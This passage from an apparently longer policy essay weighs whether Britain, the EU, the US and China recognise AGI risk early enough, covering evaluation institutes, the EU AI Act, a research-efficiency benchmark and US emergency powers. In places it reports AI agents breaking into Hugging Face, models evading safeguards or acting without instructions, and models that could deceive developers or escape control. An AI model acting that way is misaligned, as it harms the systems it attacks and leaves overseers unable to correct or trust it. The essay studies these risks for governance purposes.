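By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. That is close to the $84 million that Rosen and Covino proposed as a minimum for its American counterpart, CAISI, though Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's. The institute tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release in 2024, and later tested Mythos. On the five-level scale, Britain has gone furthest in assessment, and has an organisation and a budget to support it.

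In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, said the service needed to prepare for "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He dismissed Hollywood scenarios but thought it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. He spoke six months before Mythos and nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is some evidence that security services can notice such dangers before an incident.

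Britain has much less authority. The institute can test a model only if the company agrees, and most of the leading companies are American. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but had not published a bill by the end of 2025. If the institute found a model that could escape its developer's control, it could warn ministers and the company, but ministers would have no AI law they could use to stop the training.

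### Europe's power to fine

The European Union has strong legal powers but no intelligence service to support them, which makes it almost the opposite of Britain. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Companies that make such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and a code of practice from July 2025 lists loss of control among the main risks to assess.

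Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Unlike the American letter of June, these powers rest on a permanent law with published criteria.

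Europe's powers may soon face their first big test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month over their agents' break-ins. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so doesn't cover the tests that led to the break-ins. If they are right, Europe's powers begin only when a company puts a model on the market.

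The Act also exempts AI used only for defence or national security, areas that member states control themselves. Europe's recognition of the hazard therefore comes mostly from regulators who protect consumers and the single market, and is weak evidence of what its militaries and intelligence agencies think.

European leaders do see AI as an asset. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. That May she said the Commission now expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, instead of around 2050. Scientists asked her to withdraw the claim after the Commission disclosed that it had relied partly on statements by the heads of AI companies. Her forecast was bolder than anything in the American directives of 2026, but Europe's binding commitments still treat AI as a hazard.

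### How one state's recognition can cause another's

A state that can't examine a technology can judge it by how a better-informed rival behaves. Suppose the United States restricts access to a model. Chinese officials may reason that the Americans have tested it and wouldn't disrupt a leading company without good reason, so they start to protect and fund their own models. American officials then see this as proof that China is racing, and do more themselves. Flyorov drew a similar inference about a rival from the missing physics papers, before Stalin restarted work on uranium.

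The United States and China could each come to prioritise AGI because they believe the other is racing to build it, even if both are wrong. The US-China commission called for an American AGI programme without showing that China had one. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* recommended that Washington fund alternative routes to general AI and look more closely at Chinese research. An analyst in Beijing could cite either document as evidence that the United States had decided to race for AGI.

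Recognition of AGI's importance to national security can also spread between allies, which share information more willingly than rivals do. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could change cyber operations within months rather than years. A joint warning makes it easier for an intelligence service with no model of its own to take the subject seriously, but the five governments may be repeating the assessment of only one or two of them.

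There is some evidence that rivalry leads governments to take AI seriously. Two professors who had advised Beijing on AI told the New York Times in 2017 that AlphaGo's victory over the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol was a kind of "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. But the officials were reacting to a foreign company's product, not to a foreign government's recognition of AI's importance.

The summer of 2026 is a better test. China's reported talks with Alibaba and ByteDance came less than four weeks after the US Commerce Department's letter and had a similar aim. They also went against Beijing's interest in giving models away to win users abroad, so officials must have had a fairly strong reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* recounts that in late April the White House accused Chinese companies of copying American models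 on an "industrial scale". That accusation may have encouraged Beijing to treat the theft of models as a security matter too. But Mythos was alarming enough to explain much of the response without any example from Washington, and the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

Individual researchers describe the same pressure. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who expects AI to match him at his specialised programming within a year. Liu sees no point in slowing down because other companies' models would end his career anyway. He especially distrusts Anthropic with the most advanced AI.

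All this spreads the belief that AI matters, and perhaps that it is a weapon, but it may do much less to spread belief in AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge gradually from machines that learn in the physical world, while Americans expect software to improve itself suddenly. China has factories but too few chips, while America has chips but too few factories. Qian concludes that neither country is well placed to recognise what the other is building. A Chinese analyst could dismiss signs of automated research in California, and an American could mistake a robotics programme in Wuhan for ordinary industrial policy.

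Awareness of the danger can also spread across borders. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that warnings by Anthropic's researchers attracted attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. But Anthropic's chief executive also wants Washington to curb China's AI, a call that China's foreign ministry rejected in September, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). This gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that American warnings about safety are meant to hold their country back.

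The United States and China agreed on 26 September to set up a regular dialogue on AI, as ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting gave little further detail, so it isn't clear whether Xi thought he had agreed to any specific limits, either on AGI or on autonomous weapons.

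## Whether governments can act in the time available

Any guardrails that Washington and Beijing agree on will have to take effect before AGI arrives, and so will any law or plan that either government makes alone. Recognition is early enough only if

**lead time > institutional lag**

Lead time runs from when a government recognizes a technology to when the technology first works. Institutional lag runs from when a government decides to act to when the action takes effect. The time officials spend deciding also uses up lead time.

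Suppose officials recognise in January 2027 that AGI is coming, argue for six months, and pass a law that takes effect a year later, in July 2028. The law would be in force six months before AGI if AGI arrives in January 2029, but would come six months too late if it arrives in January 2028. The delay therefore matters mainly if the shorter forecasts are right.

### Thirteen months and a factor of 22

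Section 1535, Congress's order to the Pentagon to plan for AGI, became law on 18 December 2025, and the committee's report is due about 13 months later, on 31 January 2027. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) covers most of that period. It measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments and learn from the results, which is one part of AI research, and found that the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

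13.4 ÷ 3 ≈ 4.5 doublings, and 2^4.5 ≈ 22

If the trend continues, the best models will be about 22 times as efficient at this work when the report is due as they were when Congress ordered it. The study came out in October 2026, so at least the last three months of that growth, or about one doubling, are extrapolation. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, which gives a factor of about 6 to 240.

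The legislators who set the deadline had little reason to expect this. Jaffe and Sherburn date the change of pace to 11 December 2025, a week before the act became law. Until then the doubling time had been 14 months, and at that rate models would have become only about twice as efficient by the report's due date.

The benchmark has eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposes experiments, and the same second AI each time writes the code and runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts do the same job and used the best attempt at each task as the standard. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40 scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3, with an average cost of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the humans.

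The factor of 22 covers only the computing time needed to reach a given result, so it doesn't mean that AI research will go 22 times faster. The quality of the final results doubled at a steady rate, every 14.6 months, which is less than one doubling in the committee's 13.4 months. The tasks also had clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

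TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for real inventions in 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments, and found none. The human experts' submissions contained none either, which weakens the evidence for a human advantage.

Some AI forecasts depend on the quantity the study measures. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, but it would cut lead time by about 19 months, which is longer than Congress gave the committee to write its report.

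The committee can revise the report until the last day, so it needn't be out of date when it appears. But it will only be an assessment. If Congress put its recommendations into the following defence act, which usually passes in December, they would become law about two years after Section 1535 did.

### Why governments are slow

Some measures take effect within months, while others take a year or more. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that companies were starting to send the government their safety test results three months after President Biden's order.

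| Measure | Time from decision to effect |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department letter on Anthropic's models, 2026 | Almost none |
| Safety-test reports under Biden's order, 2023 | 3 months |
| Section 1535 report on AGI | 13 months |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act | 18 months after passage |
| First required assessments of the Pentagon's major AI systems | 24 months |

The fast measures required companies to hand something over or stop doing something, while the slow ones require the government to build something itself, such as a body of experts, a set of tests or a regulator. A government with little time left could therefore still halt a project, but it might be unable to judge which project to halt or what to do next.

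Finding staff is one of the main difficulties, as the Pentagon's responsible-AI office suggests, where seven of the ten posts are vacant. In a report of 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that staff shortages had limited the Pentagon office's work. Oliverio adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April. The office's working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because staff were busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI.

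GAO was examining the use of ordinary military AI, and the Pentagon may have hired people since February. But the council's lapse is a bad sign for the AI Futures committee, which also depends on people with other jobs. Basumallik and colleagues think letters and hearings from even one or a few interested members of Congress could keep the committee from being neglected.

Officials also learn about new AI abilities later than the companies do. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, observe that laboratories increasingly understand what their models can do "weeks or months" before the institutions that must defend against misuse can prepare. They propose voluntary government tests two or three weeks before release, which could give hospitals and local governments some time to protect their computers. The tests would do less to warn of automated AI research, because a company can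 do that research with a model it hasn't released.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from Jim Banks, who had asked Hegseth about the committee, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. Large AI contractors would have to disclose who can access their models' weights and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted without instructions, which suggests the Pentagon may lack this information about its own suppliers. They would also have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours. The Pentagon would have 180 days after the bill's passage to write the rules.

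The bill applies to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million, so it wouldn't need to create a new regulator. But it would miss any company below that threshold. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies but not with Anthropic, where METR later found that AI was speeding up research.

### Powers already in law

Governments can avoid much of the delay if they already have the legal power they need. President Trump said in September that existing laws were enough to deal with threats from AI, but experts warned that the government had never tested its Cold War-era powers on frontier models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

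The most important of these laws is the Defense Production Act, whose remaining powers are in three titles. Title I lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other work, and perhaps make them accept new contracts. It also lets the president "allocate" materials, services and facilities, as the government did with aluminium and copper during the Korean War. Title III provides loans, subsidies and purchase commitments for industries the military needs. Title VII lets officials demand information, which is the power Biden used. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* notes that the Commerce Department had mostly used this power to survey industries, and had last surveyed American AI in 1994.

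Title VII also lets agency heads hire people outside the normal civil service at higher salaries, which might fill some empty posts. And it protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. LawAI suggested in 2024 that such an agreement could pause AI development or set its pace. This became more relevant in September 2026, when the heads of several leading companies endorsed the idea of slowing down together.

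Export controls can work even faster. Under the rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company's activity by sending it a letter. The department's June letter to Anthropic worked in much this way. But the rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download, so they are of little use once a company has published a model's weights.

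| Power | What it allows | Use on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Put government orders first; allocate goods and services | Threatened against Anthropic in February 2026, then dropped |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | Pay for industrial capacity | Support for circuit boards and chip packaging from 2023, but not for AI models |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Demand information; protect voluntary agreements | Safety reports from 2024; no known agreement to slow development |
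| Export controls | Require a licence to share technology with foreigners | Advanced chips since 2022; Anthropic's models in June 2026 |
| Supply-chain-risk label | Keep a supplier out of military contracts | Anthropic in 2026, followed by a lawsuit |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict foreign dealings in a declared emergency | Investment in Chinese AI, but no known use on American developers |
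| Communications Act of 1934 | Control communications facilities in an emergency | No known use |

None of these laws clearly lets an official stop a company from training a model. The allocation power in Title I comes closest. LawAI describes how the government might reserve scarce chips for companies that meet its safety conditions, or order other companies to work on something less dangerous first. It considers such aggressive use unlikely, partly because administrations have been reluctant to use the power at all. Ball and Frazier doubt that the act even allows compulsory testing, and they think courts would reject a review system based on the last two laws in the table.

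Most of the Defense Production Act was also due to expire in December 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The government still relies on it for other purposes. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports a formal finding on 11 June that problems with defence production might threaten national security. The next day, the Commerce Department used export controls rather than the Act to restrict Anthropic's models.

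### Control by steps

Officials may be able to benefit from a power without using it. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use Title I of the Defense Production Act unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that Hegseth didn't need a sound legal case, so long as the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Other leading companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

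But Anthropic refused, and the administration dropped the threat and instead tried to exclude the company from government business. This kind of pressure works quickly on companies that want to cooperate or fear the consequences of refusing. It is least reliable when a company cares a lot about the issue, as a company easily could if the government wanted to stop it from finishing the first AGI.

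The argument for "soft nationalisation" is that a government can gain control without ownership through a series of smaller steps. In *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?*, Seth Herd recommends a post on the subject, but thinks that post overestimates how hard it would be to control the laboratories. Officials might first ask for briefings, then test models, vet staff and approve customers, and finally claim a say in what a company trains. They would learn about the technology at each step before taking the next. By the time they want real control, they may already have overcome much of the institutional lag.

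The US government took several of these steps in 2026. It tested models with the companies' consent, influenced who could use Mythos, and reserved the right to restore controls on Anthropic. One commenter on Herd's post objected that a takeover would require both parties to prepare in secret, which would be difficult when technology companies carry politicians' messages and influence what voters read. Herd replied that OpenAI and Anthropic don't control the media, and that existing security laws would probably be enough. The June letter supports Herd's second point, at least in practice, because the Commerce Department acted without asking Congress for a new law.

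But control over customers doesn't necessarily give governments control over training. The administration's later steps mostly relied on the companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards. That could be quicker than setting up a federal regulator, but officials would still depend on the companies for information unless they kept a right to inspect.

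Early steps can also be ambiguous, because the same step could bring a company under official influence or help it avoid official control. After OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, on its board in 2024, someone replying to Herd suggested that this might be what government involvement looks like. Herd thought it might mean the government was already watching the company, or that OpenAI was trying to reassure people about its security before anyone intervened.

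Herd is probably right that armed officials could enter a laboratory and demand a part in every important decision, which would settle within a day who was in charge. But it wouldn't show them whether a model was deceiving its developers, or whether another month of training was safe. Taking control in steps shortens the lag only if the government hires people who can answer such questions along the way, and the Pentagon's vacancies suggest that this hiring is going slowly.

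### Acting in a hurry

A government that becomes alarmed late has to use whatever powers it has, even if Congress designed them for something else. In February Hegseth gave Anthropic what the law firm Jones Walker calls a 72-hour ultimatum, backed by a law about industrial production. When that failed, he turned to a law meant to protect the military from suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage. An article in Lawfare argues that his designation of Anthropic under that law went beyond what it allows, and that the findings needed to support the designation don't hold up. Rozenshtein points out that the two threats were also hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic's technology as essential to national defence and the other treated the company as a danger to it.

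Because the dispute was about contract terms, it tells us more about how crude the government's tools are than about how officials act when they fear AGI. The June letter, which left both Americans and foreigners without access to two models, is closer to an example of officials acting on that fear. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called it a "chaotic federal ban" and said it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

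Shutting down an AI for everyone is a crude measure, but it would be worth a few weeks of lost business if the AI were about to escape its developers' control. If the danger turned out to be minor, though, companies and voters would have more reason to resist the next order. A court might also suspend even a justified order. Rozenshtein expects Anthropic would have complied with a Title I order under protest and immediately asked a court to suspend it, which courts can sometimes do within days. If a judge did that while a model was automating its developer's research, the government could lose control at a critical moment, over a legal question that Congress could have settled years earlier.
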